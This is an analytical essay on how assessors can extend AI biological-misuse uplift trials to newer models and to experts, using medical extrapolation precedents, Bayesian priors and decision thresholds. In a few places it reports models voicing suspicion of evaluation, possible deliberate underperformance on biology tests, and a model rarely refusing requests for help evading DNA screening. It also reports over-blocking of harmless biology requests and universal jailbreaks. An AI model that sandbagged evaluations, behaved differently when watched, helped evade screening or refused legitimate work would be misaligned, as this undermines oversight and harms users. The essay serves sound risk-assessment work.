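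Steel proposes comparing only the stages where the two mechanisms are likely to differ, ideally including a late stage that any effect has to pass through. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but did not appear to in mice, and nobody could ethically run a trial on people. Researchers found that mice are extremely good at making the poison harmless in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans aren't. Human cells in a dish also developed the same type of mutation as rats. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without tracing every step in a living person.

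Khosrowi points out that people had already been exposed to aflatoxins. Researchers had data on their liver cancer rates and wanted to know whether the poison had contributed to them. It is much harder to predict the effect of something nobody in the new setting has tried. For example, free bed nets won't prevent malaria if people use them for fishing, and data from a place that has never had free nets can't show how people there will use them. Researchers could still test part of the mechanism by checking whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes.

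An unreleased AI model is like the bed nets in that no novice has used it yet. But its developer can still give it the questions that trial participants asked, check whether the answers have improved, and examine the network to see whether the model worked them out or recalled them. None of this requires a new trial or full knowledge of the effect, so direct inspection escapes the circle for the model's part of the mechanism.

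Comparing a new model's answers with the old one's doesn't show what users will do with them. A match at a late stage is good evidence of a match at earlier ones, since any important difference there should have shown up by then. But a match at an early stage doesn't guarantee a match later, and the model's answer comes before anything the user does with it. Assessors therefore have to take the later stages from the old trial and assume that novices will treat the new model's advice as they treated the old one's.

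The new model could itself make that assumption false. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers were better off at first, but landowners then needed faster harvests and rented machines, which reduced the wages of poorer villagers. Similarly, novices with a more reliable model might stop checking its answers against videos and catch fewer of the mistakes it still makes. Watching a handful of novices use the new model for a few days could reveal such a change, although the study would be far too small to measure uplift.

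### An allowance for newer models

Assessors can include this uncertainty in the calculation from the previous section. An assessor who started with prior C, the very wide prior for an unknown mechanism, ended with about a 6% chance that the models at least doubled novices' success. That figure applies only to the models in the trial. For a newer model, the assessor adds a change to the logarithm of the risk ratio. If the change is independent of the old estimate, their means add, and so do their variances.

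An undirected change has a mean of zero, so the assessor doesn't claim to know whether uplift has risen or fallen. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the new ratio is likely to be between a quarter and four times the old one. An informed change might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the ratio has probably risen by about 65%, with a 95% range from an 8% fall to a tripling.

| Estimate, starting from prior C | Median ratio (95% range) | Chance that the ratio is below 0.5 | Chance that the ratio exceeds 2 |
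|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the trial | 0.83 (0.27 to 2.55) | 18% | 6% |
| Newer model, undirected change | 0.83 (0.14 to 4.9) | 29% | 17% |
| Newer model, informed change | 1.38 (0.39 to 4.9) | 6% | 28% |

The undirected change nearly triples the chance of a doubling, only because the assessor is less sure of the answer. It also raises the chance that the newer model would more than halve novices' success, from 18% to 29%. That increase seems implausible for a more capable model, which is a good reason to look for evidence about what has changed.

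An assessor could justify the informed change by showing that developers had fixed a known cause of failure. The reanalysis of the trial's transcripts by Rodriguez and colleagues offers a possible example, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices on the second core task. The earlier rough calculation suggested that correcting all the planning errors might have doubled success on that task. An increase of 65% allows for an incomplete fix and for people who fail elsewhere in the sequence, but the exact figure is a judgement. Using the transcripts here doesn't count the trial twice, because they help estimate the difference between the models, not the result for the old ones.

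The informed estimate is more precise than the undirected one (a standard deviation of 0.64 instead of 0.90 on the log scale), but it puts the chance of a doubling at 28% instead of 17%. Understanding why a trial found no uplift can therefore increase the estimated risk from the next model.

The allowance has an even larger effect on prior B, held by someone with good evidence that the old model lacked the ability. After the trial, that person put the chance of a doubling at about 0.01%. Allowing for an undirected change raises it to 16%, almost the same as for someone who knew nothing about the mechanism. The increase is reasonable because the evidence concerned one model and the developer may have trained the next one on different data. If the developer filtered the new model's data in the same way and repeated the tests, a much smaller allowance would be reasonable. With a standard deviation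 of 0.2, the chance would be about 0.5%.

### Benchmarks that stand in for trials

SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmarks whose scores track how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune response can be used to estimate protection against disease. Researchers would match the failures and successes recorded in a trial to benchmarks that test the same abilities. They would then check whether models that differ in uplift also differ by a similar amount on those benchmarks. If so, a few good trials could support many more cheap tests, including tests of models before release.

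Medicine has a long and mixed record with such surrogate endpoints. An estimated 500,000 Americans a year were taking the heart drugs that CAST found to be deadly (Molenberghs, 2023, *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*).

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide for doctors, says that a surrogate must correlate strongly with the outcome that matters to patients, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture its net effect on that outcome. Surrogates often fail the second condition. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't, but a drug that shrinks more tumours won't necessarily make patients live longer. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* explains a more formal version of the second condition, which is that once we know the result on the surrogate,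 knowing which treatment the patient received should add no information about the final outcome.

A benchmark score can stand in for a new uplift trial only if models with the same score give their users the same uplift, and that could easily be false. One model might explain its answers in terms a novice can follow, while another gives answers that only someone with years of training would understand. Researchers would have to compare uplift across models to find out. Showing that people who got better answers during a trial were more successful isn't enough, since those people may just have been more careful.

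The Active Site trial can't provide that comparison, because participants could switch freely between models. Even a dozen trials of the same size might not be enough if each produced an interval as wide as 0.24 to 2.62. Future trials could assign each person to one model and compare progress through the intermediate steps.

A good correlate may also stop predicting the outcome once people rely on it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, if a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies will rush to sell products that lower it, and researchers will then need to check whether it still predicts the disease. SecureBio worries that a developer could similarly suppress a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability while the ability keeps growing. It also warns that real-world usefulness can jump when a model crosses a threshold nobody identified in advance, as happened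 with coding agents.

Statisticians who assess surrogates also consider whether a new treatment works in a similar way to the treatments used to validate the surrogate. Internal evidence could help researchers make the same comparison between AI models. If earlier models got their scores by reasoning and a new one has memorised the answers, the same score shouldn't lead to the same prediction of uplift.

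Narrow correlates are probably the most promising. A benchmark built from the decisions that caused trial participants to fail would directly test something they needed to get right. If a model with the right tools and prompts scored poorly, that would be decent evidence that those decisions were still an obstacle. A good score would show that this obstacle had gone, but not how many novices would fail at the next one.

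### How medicine extends adult results to children

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a medicine works in adults and doctors want to give it to children. To spare children unnecessary trials, regulators sometimes let companies rely partly on the adult results. The rules for this are in ICH E11A, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators from different countries agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) took effect in January 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued the same guidance as *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024).

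A company compares the disease, the drug's pharmacology (how the body processes it and how it acts) and the response to treatment in adults and children. In the past, regulators often asked simply whether the disease was the same. Under E11A, similarity is a matter of degree, and the company has to list what it doesn't know. Those gaps determine how much new evidence it needs. For partial-onset seizures, where the evidence of similarity is strong, the company may only need to find a dose that gives children the same exposure as adults. Where there is more doubt, it may have to run a randomised trial in children.

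Knowing the mechanism behind a trial result can support extrapolating it to another group or rule that out. Most causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but one disease of the heart muscle is similar in both, so a company can extrapolate adult results only to children with that disease. If a drug acts only on a receptor that babies lack for their first six months, it should have no effect on them during that time, however well it works in adults.

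For uplift, the task and its obstacles would correspond to the disease, the model's abilities to pharmacology, and the way users act on advice to the response to treatment. A model with a minor update might need no new trial if it answered the old trial's questions in the same way. If a model no longer made an error that had held novices back, a small trial of the affected task could be enough. An agent that did most of the work itself would need a full trial, because the old results about users would hardly apply.

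Some of E11A's more technical advice would be useful immediately. It warns that overlapping confidence intervals are often a poor basis for concluding that two populations respond alike. Intervals in uplift trials are so wide that almost any two results would overlap. If analysts pool data from both populations but have too little from the new one, the old data can hide a real difference. Expert opinion is generally not enough without an assessment of the evidence behind it. Companies also have to check their assumptions against the new data they collect.

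The precedent has an important limitation. A company usually wants to extrapolate a benefit that trials have found in adults, while someone judging misuse risk may want to extrapolate a finding of no significant uplift. The Active Site trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its null result is a weak basis for extrapolation. SecureBio adds that wrongly ruling out a biological risk would be far worse than wrongly raising the alarm. A positive result would be easier to extrapolate to newer models. As a reader commented on SecureBio's post, if one model gives uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards work.

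### From novices to experts

Reweighting can't turn the Active Site results into an estimate for experts, because it requires the effect at each level of experience and the trial had no experts. Of the participants, 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that experience changed how much models helped with cell culture (P = 0.27), but they were mostly comparing beginners with other beginners. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning tended to do better at the task, by a similar amount with or without models, so there was no sign that models helped stronger reasoners more.

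An assessor also can't apply the novices' result directly to experts, because the prediction for experts depends on how the assessor expresses the novices' gain. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, and 40% of experts succeed without it. If the risk ratio carries over, 80% of experts would succeed with the model. If the gain in percentage points carries over, 45% would, and if the odds ratio carries over, about 58% would. Which of these is right depends on what stops the experts who fail and whether the model can help with it.

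Trained researchers have reported successful work with AI "co-scientists", while novices in the trial gained little. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because experts are better at questioning a model and spotting its mistakes. But experts also have fewer gaps in their knowledge for a model to fill, so the same advice could help them less.

If experts learn to exploit new models first, waiting for a trial to show novice uplift would delay the warning. Novices still matter because there are far more of them. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now because they will be substantially harder to run than novice trials. Experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight.

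Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do. To account for this, a trial can have each expert do two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, with half of them starting with the model. This compares each expert with themselves, although anything they learn from the model on the first task could help them on the second.

E11A strongly recommends including adolescents in the adult trial, or studying them in parallel, when they are similar enough to adults. Their results can then help extend the findings to younger children. An uplift trial could similarly recruit people with some laboratory training, such as technicians or graduate students, alongside the novices. SecureBio's author guesses that the first people to misuse AI in biology will have been almost capable of it already and will have needed only a little extra help. Including people with partial training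 would measure uplift for something close to that group and begin to show whether uplift rises or falls with experience.

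## Judging misuse risk when the mechanism is poorly understood

To apply a trial's result to a new model or a new group of users, assessors need some idea of why the trial came out as it did, and they often have only a vague one. They may have no explanation of how a model would help its users, several competing explanations, or a single convincing one that could still be wrong. They need a different kind of prior in each situation.

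When nobody has proposed a mechanism, a wide prior is appropriate. Prior C from the earlier calculation is an example, with a 95% range for the risk ratio of 0.1 to 10. A prior like this might suit the case of an AI agent running an automated laboratory for a novice, which researchers have barely studied.

When several explanations compete, the assessor should work out a separate prior under each and report the results side by side. For example, people disagree about whether the novices in the Active Site trial lacked tacit knowledge or followed wrong advice. Suppose the next model has a 2% chance of doubling novices' success if the problem was a lack of tacit knowledge, and a 40% chance if it was wrong advice. Averaging the two gives 21%, which neither side believes. It also hides a disagreement that researchers could test. If 2% and 40% would lead to the same decision, that decision can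 be made without settling the disagreement. Otherwise, someone has to judge how likely each explanation is, and should state the weights they used.

When an assessor has one good explanation that might be wrong, they can use a weighted mixture of two priors, the one that follows from the explanation and the wide one they would hold without it.

### Leaving room for a mistake

Suppose an assessor has internal evidence that favours uplift, as in prior A (a median ratio of 2), but thinks there is an even chance that the explanation behind it is wrong. The assessor therefore weights A and C equally. Before the Active Site trial, this mixture gives a 39% chance that the models at least doubled novices' success, the average of 50% under A and 28% under C. After the trial, the chance falls to about 15%.

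Nearly all of that fall comes from lower estimates within each prior, to 25% under A and 6% under C. The assessor's trust in the explanation hardly changes. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each prior by how probable that prior made the trial's result:

new weight on A = (weight on A × L_A) ÷ (weight on A × L_A + weight on C × L_C)

Here L is the height of a bell curve at the observed result. The curve has the prior's mean, and its variance is the prior's variance plus the trial's. L is 0.245 for A and 0.292 for C, so the weight on A falls only from 50% to 46%.

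The observed ratio of 0.79 reduces the weight on A only a little because the trial was imprecise. A result below 1 would not have been very surprising even if the true ratio was 2. Prior C also spreads its probability so widely that it made no particular result very likely. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would reduce the weight on A to 18%, and the choice of prior would then hardly matter.

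Mixing priors makes more difference when the explanation is reassuring. Under prior B, which rests on evidence that the model lacks the ability, the chance of a doubling given the trial results is about one in 7,000. If an assessor puts 90% of the weight on B and 10% on C, the chance rises to about one in 280. About 96% of that chance comes from the possibility that the evidence of absence is misleading, so further tests of the same kind would do little to reduce it, and checking whether those tests can be trusted would help more.

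The same 10% makes a mistake much easier to correct. In the earlier example, where the true risk ratio was 3, a trial would need only about 175 people in each group to raise the posterior median above 2 with the mixture, compared with 730 with B alone.

There is no formula for choosing the weights, but drugs with plausible mechanisms often fail, which suggests that even half the weight may be too much to give an explanation that researchers haven't tested with users.

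### What failed attempts can prove

Testers can also argue that a model lacks an ability by showing that it keeps failing, without explaining why. But ruling out even a low success rate takes many failures. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, it will fail 60 independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 4.9%. After 60 straight failures, then, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

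A success rate of 4.9% could still be dangerous. Someone who made 20 independent attempts and could recognise a good answer would get at least one about 63% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out the statistics of claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous ability had too few attempts to support the policy claims attached to them. They also propose that testers check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. This method needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent.

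Testing several abilities takes even more attempts. A developer who tests ten abilities and wants 95% confidence that all ten conclusions are correct could use the Bonferroni correction, which requires 99.5% confidence in each. Sixty failures in sixty attempts at one ability would then rule out only success rates above 8.5%.

All these limits apply to the model as the testers used it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. More attempts with the original setup would have measured the model's success rate with that setup more precisely, but would not have shown how much the improvements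 could raise it.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing a model's behaviour can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons much the same in February 2026, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and warned that clearly ruling out such help might soon become difficult or impossible.

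To judge misuse risk, however, testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do, not find everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, especially if the testers can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. They are less confident that testers can outdo states, and attackers who can download a model have almost the same advantages as testers.

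Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were more likely than its other recent models to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that deliberate underperformance could explain slightly lower scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests, but offers no direct evidence.

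Evidence about how a model was trained can strengthen the conclusion, after a run of failures, that it can't do a task. Suppose a model succeeds at a task either 2% of the time or practically never. At a 2% success rate, it would fail 60 attempts in a row about 30% of the time. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should give the 2% rate a 23% chance after seeing 60 failures. Someone who initially gave the 2% rate only a 5% chance, because the developer had filtered the relevant text out of the training data, should now give it about 1.5%.

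### How likely a danger has to be

Since no amount of testing will reduce the probability of danger to zero, somebody has to decide how low is low enough. Suppose that failing to act on a real danger costs K times as much as a false alarm. If the danger is real with probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of pK, and applying safeguards has an expected cost of 1 − p. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

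p > 1 ÷ (1 + K)

The threshold is 4.8% for K = 20 and 9.1% for K = 10. In the table, a model counts as dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success, an arbitrary cutoff chosen for illustration. The table shows how large K must be for safeguards to be worthwhile after the Active Site trial.

| Prior | Chance of a doubling after the trial | Safeguards worthwhile if K exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A: mechanism favours uplift | 25% | 3 |
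| Half A, half C | 15% | 6 |
| C: mechanism unknown | 6% | 15 |
| 90% B, 10% C | 0.4% | 275 |
| B: mechanism tells against uplift | 0.01% | 7,000 |

At K = 20, someone with prior A or C should apply safeguards and someone with prior B should not. At K = 10, prior A and the mixture of A and C justify safeguards, but B and C alone do not. Two people who read the same trial could make opposite decisions because they disagree about the mechanism, K or both, and publishing their priors and values of K would show where they disagree.

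K also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half of the harm instead of all of it, applying them does about half as much good, so K is about half as large.

### Whether ignorance always justifies restriction

This rule appears to reward ignorance. An assessor who knows nothing about a model can adopt a wide prior, which always leaves some chance of a large uplift, and a large enough K will then justify restricting the model. An assessor who wanted to restrict the model would have no reason to learn more about it.

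But even a small trial limits how much a wide prior can raise the estimated risk. Widening prior C to a range of 0.01 to 100 raises the chance of a doubling, given the Active Site trial's results, only from 6% to 7%. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would bring that chance below 0.01%, and safeguards would then be justified only if K exceeded 10,000. Poor understanding of the mechanism is therefore a reason to restrict a model while researchers run a trial, but a poor reason to keep restricting it after a large trial has found no uplift.

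The objection is harder to answer when nobody can run a large enough trial, or when each new model comes out before the trial of the last one finishes. In the earlier calculation for a newer model, with no information about what had changed, the chance of a doubling was 17%. A developer that releases a new model every few months could stay at that level indefinitely and cite ignorance each time.

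The better reply is that K depends on the response being considered as well as on the danger. A 6% chance of danger justifies any measure whose burden is less than about a sixteenth of the harm it would prevent if the danger is real. The same uncertainty might therefore easily justify a mild restriction, such as logging suspicious requests, but not a severe one, such as withholding a model from every biologist. Uncertainty is a stronger reason to delay releasing a downloadable model, because developers can't take the model back once it's released.

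False alarms do cause problems. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies for no reason. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, Anthropic made the model block about 85% fewer biology requests because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The model continued to refuse work with both beneficial and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

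In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security. A less capable model answers the requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. False alarms therefore do less harm, which raises K and makes it reasonable to keep safeguards at a lower probability of danger. However, this arrangement also adds the risk that attackers will pass the checks.

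### From uplift to harm

Doubling novices' success would matter little if almost nobody tried to cause harm, or if nearly every attempt failed anyway. Clymer and colleagues' "uplift model" estimates how much expected harm an AI assistant adds. It is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers assume that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer has to show that the safeguards work rather than that the assistant lacks dangerous capabilities.

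The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The added harm is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (In the paper's formula for the case with no assistant, the success curve is the one for an unsafeguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

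Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. The developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. If fulfilling r requests takes time r/Q without safeguards and getting round the safeguards takes a further E(r), then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

With safeguards, attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up before they do. The table gives an invented example in which safeguards extend one month's work to three months and three months' work to twelve.

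| Time a person will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months | 20% | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | 1.3% | 6.8% | 1.8% |

With ten attempts a year, the assistant would add 0.55 successes a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them. Safeguards would lower the risk ratio from 5.2 to 1.4.

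An uplift trial could help estimate the success curves, but it measures each at only one point. The Active Site trial, for instance, shows what novices achieved in eight weeks, not what they might achieve in a year. Knowledge of mechanism could help extend the curves beyond that point. If novices fail because the model gives wrong advice about one decision, more time with the same model may not help much, whereas practice could eventually overcome poor manual skill. An assessor who is unsure which explanation is right can run the calculation for each and report both answers.

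Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that assessors can choose conservative versions. The model assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed. A helpful assistant might encourage more people to try, in which case the model would understate the added harm unless the assessor had deliberately chosen a high number. The model also assumes that an attempt takes at least two weeks, which gives the developer time to repair a safeguard that stops working. That assumption would not hold for harms that need only a few answers from the assistant.

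They also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards on any request. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit, so a developer that always responds within one month would be in time. Safeguards can also have gaps before release. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biological filters switched off, and found that the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests.

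Forecasters have estimated more directly how uplift affects harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of superforecasters and experts to imagine a 2026 repeat of the Active Site trial in which 5% of the internet group and 25% of the model group completed the core tasks. Under that scenario, the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it was 1.3%.

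These figures fit a pattern in which each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 percentage points of outbreak risk. Under that pattern, the risk depends more on the difference between success rates than on their ratio. A fivefold uplift only slightly more than doubles the total risk because much of the original 0.3% comes from sources other than novices using AI, such as laboratory accidents.

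The pattern also gives a rough idea of K. If a model doubled novices' success from 5% to 10%, outbreak risk would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. If an outbreak caused $1 trillion in damage, the added risk would mean an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Safeguards that prevented all of that loss and cost $50 million a year in lost research would give K = 19, and at $90 million K would be about 10. These costs are invented, but different reasonable guesses could change the decision for someone with prior C.

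The forecasts don't show that uplift would cause the extra risk. If novices did that well with AI, models would probably be much more capable, which could also help experts or make accidents more likely. The forecasters also didn't expect novices to do that well soon. After seeing the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

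Experts in another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, thought that safeguards could remove most of the added danger. Their median estimate of yearly epidemic risk with more capable models fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, close to the baseline, if developers adopted safeguards and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders. Experts judged the two measures together, so their estimates don't show how much of the reduction they expected from safeguards on the models. The researchers then found that models had already reached the survey's virology threshold, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

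### How developers decide now

Developers often apply safeguards when they can't rule out a danger. In August 2026, after considering test results and experts' assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model. "Critical" is the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, shows how a precautionary rating can work. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model answered 78.3% of questions correctly, just below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). In case safety training was hiding what the model knew, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a correct answer, which came to 85.0%. With this adjustment,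 the model passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

Counting refusals as correct answers may overstate a model's knowledge, but ignoring them could be much worse. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, but differs in what it will answer and who can use it. GPT-6 Astra scored only 63.3% on the same test, largely because it refused 29.2% of the questions, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. An assessor who didn't know they were the same network could have concluded that GPT-6 Astra had much less knowledge of biology.

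OpenAI's more recent GPT-6.2 models also received High ratings for biology and chemistry, as thezvi reports. Some of the company's newer tests try to measure scientific judgement instead of knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised the answers, but 21 is too few to support a strong claim that a model lacks an ability.

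Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reports only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1 and no improvement in several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Opus 5.5 therefore has the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models.

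Anthropic doesn't require an uplift trial of every model before reaching such a conclusion. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, it ran only automated tests, because the model was no more capable than one it had already assessed. Skipping the trial is sensible for CB-1, where Anthropic assumes that the danger is real and applies safeguards anyway. Anthropic also acknowledged that tacit knowledge and other practical obstacles make it difficult to estimate real-world risk from measured uplift.

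The CB-2 judgement needs better evidence because it is a claim that an ability is absent. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based it partly on an exercise in which a model had 24 hours to plan and carry out a harmless protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs requested. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on one attempt and none on the other, after getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic says it has not repeated these experiments at scale.

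Three runs are very few, and the weakness they revealed may not last. A model that gets stuck checking its work may have the scientific ability but fail to use it, and a user with better tools might get it unstuck. Internal evidence could help distinguish this from a lack of scientific understanding. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it holds its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty".

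Anthropic also tests whether its models save experts time. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

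The time savings are based on people's opinions about what would have happened without the model. A control group would have measured that directly. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. Stating a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, along with a value for K, would answer that question.

### The most informative next trial

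A new study is useful for a decision if some plausible result would change what the developer does. At K = 20, priors A and C both justify safeguards, so learning which of them is right wouldn't change the decision, but learning whether B is right could. Prior B assumes that a model without certain knowledge can't give its users much help. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use a model trained on filtered data, an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, or only the internet.

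| Main source of uplift | Filtered model compared with internet only | Unfiltered model compared with filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge from training | Little difference | Clear gain |
| General reasoning and search | Clear gain | Little difference |
| None, because users can't apply the advice | Little difference | Little difference |

Repeating the Active Site trial with a newer model would show whether that model helps, but not which of the first two explanations is right. A filtered-model trial would show both. It could also keep participants from knowing which version they had, since both versions would look the same on screen. In an ordinary uplift trial, participants know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try.

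The main practical difficulty is getting two suitable models. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. Roland and colleagues developed removable modules that would avoid the second training run, but they have tested these only in much smaller models. Researchers could use a harmless field of biology as a stand-in, as the filtering experiments did. They would also need to confirm that both models performed equally well on other subjects.

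Trial designers should also choose a main outcome that is more common than completing a long laboratory sequence. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet group did so, and a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If the main outcome were a planning decision that 25% of people got right with the filtered model and 40% with the unfiltered one, about 150 in each group would be enough. Participants could make such a decision at a computer, and a smaller laboratory study could then test whether better plans led to more successful experiments.

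Web search should be tested separately, because a filtered model might recover much of what it lacks by reading documents online. Researchers could randomly turn search on or off within both model groups, although comparing its effects between the groups would take more participants. If the filtered model gave little uplift even with search, developers would have good reason to put more weight on prior B for models trained the same way. If it helped people as much as the unfiltered model did, filtering alone would not justify weaker safeguards.
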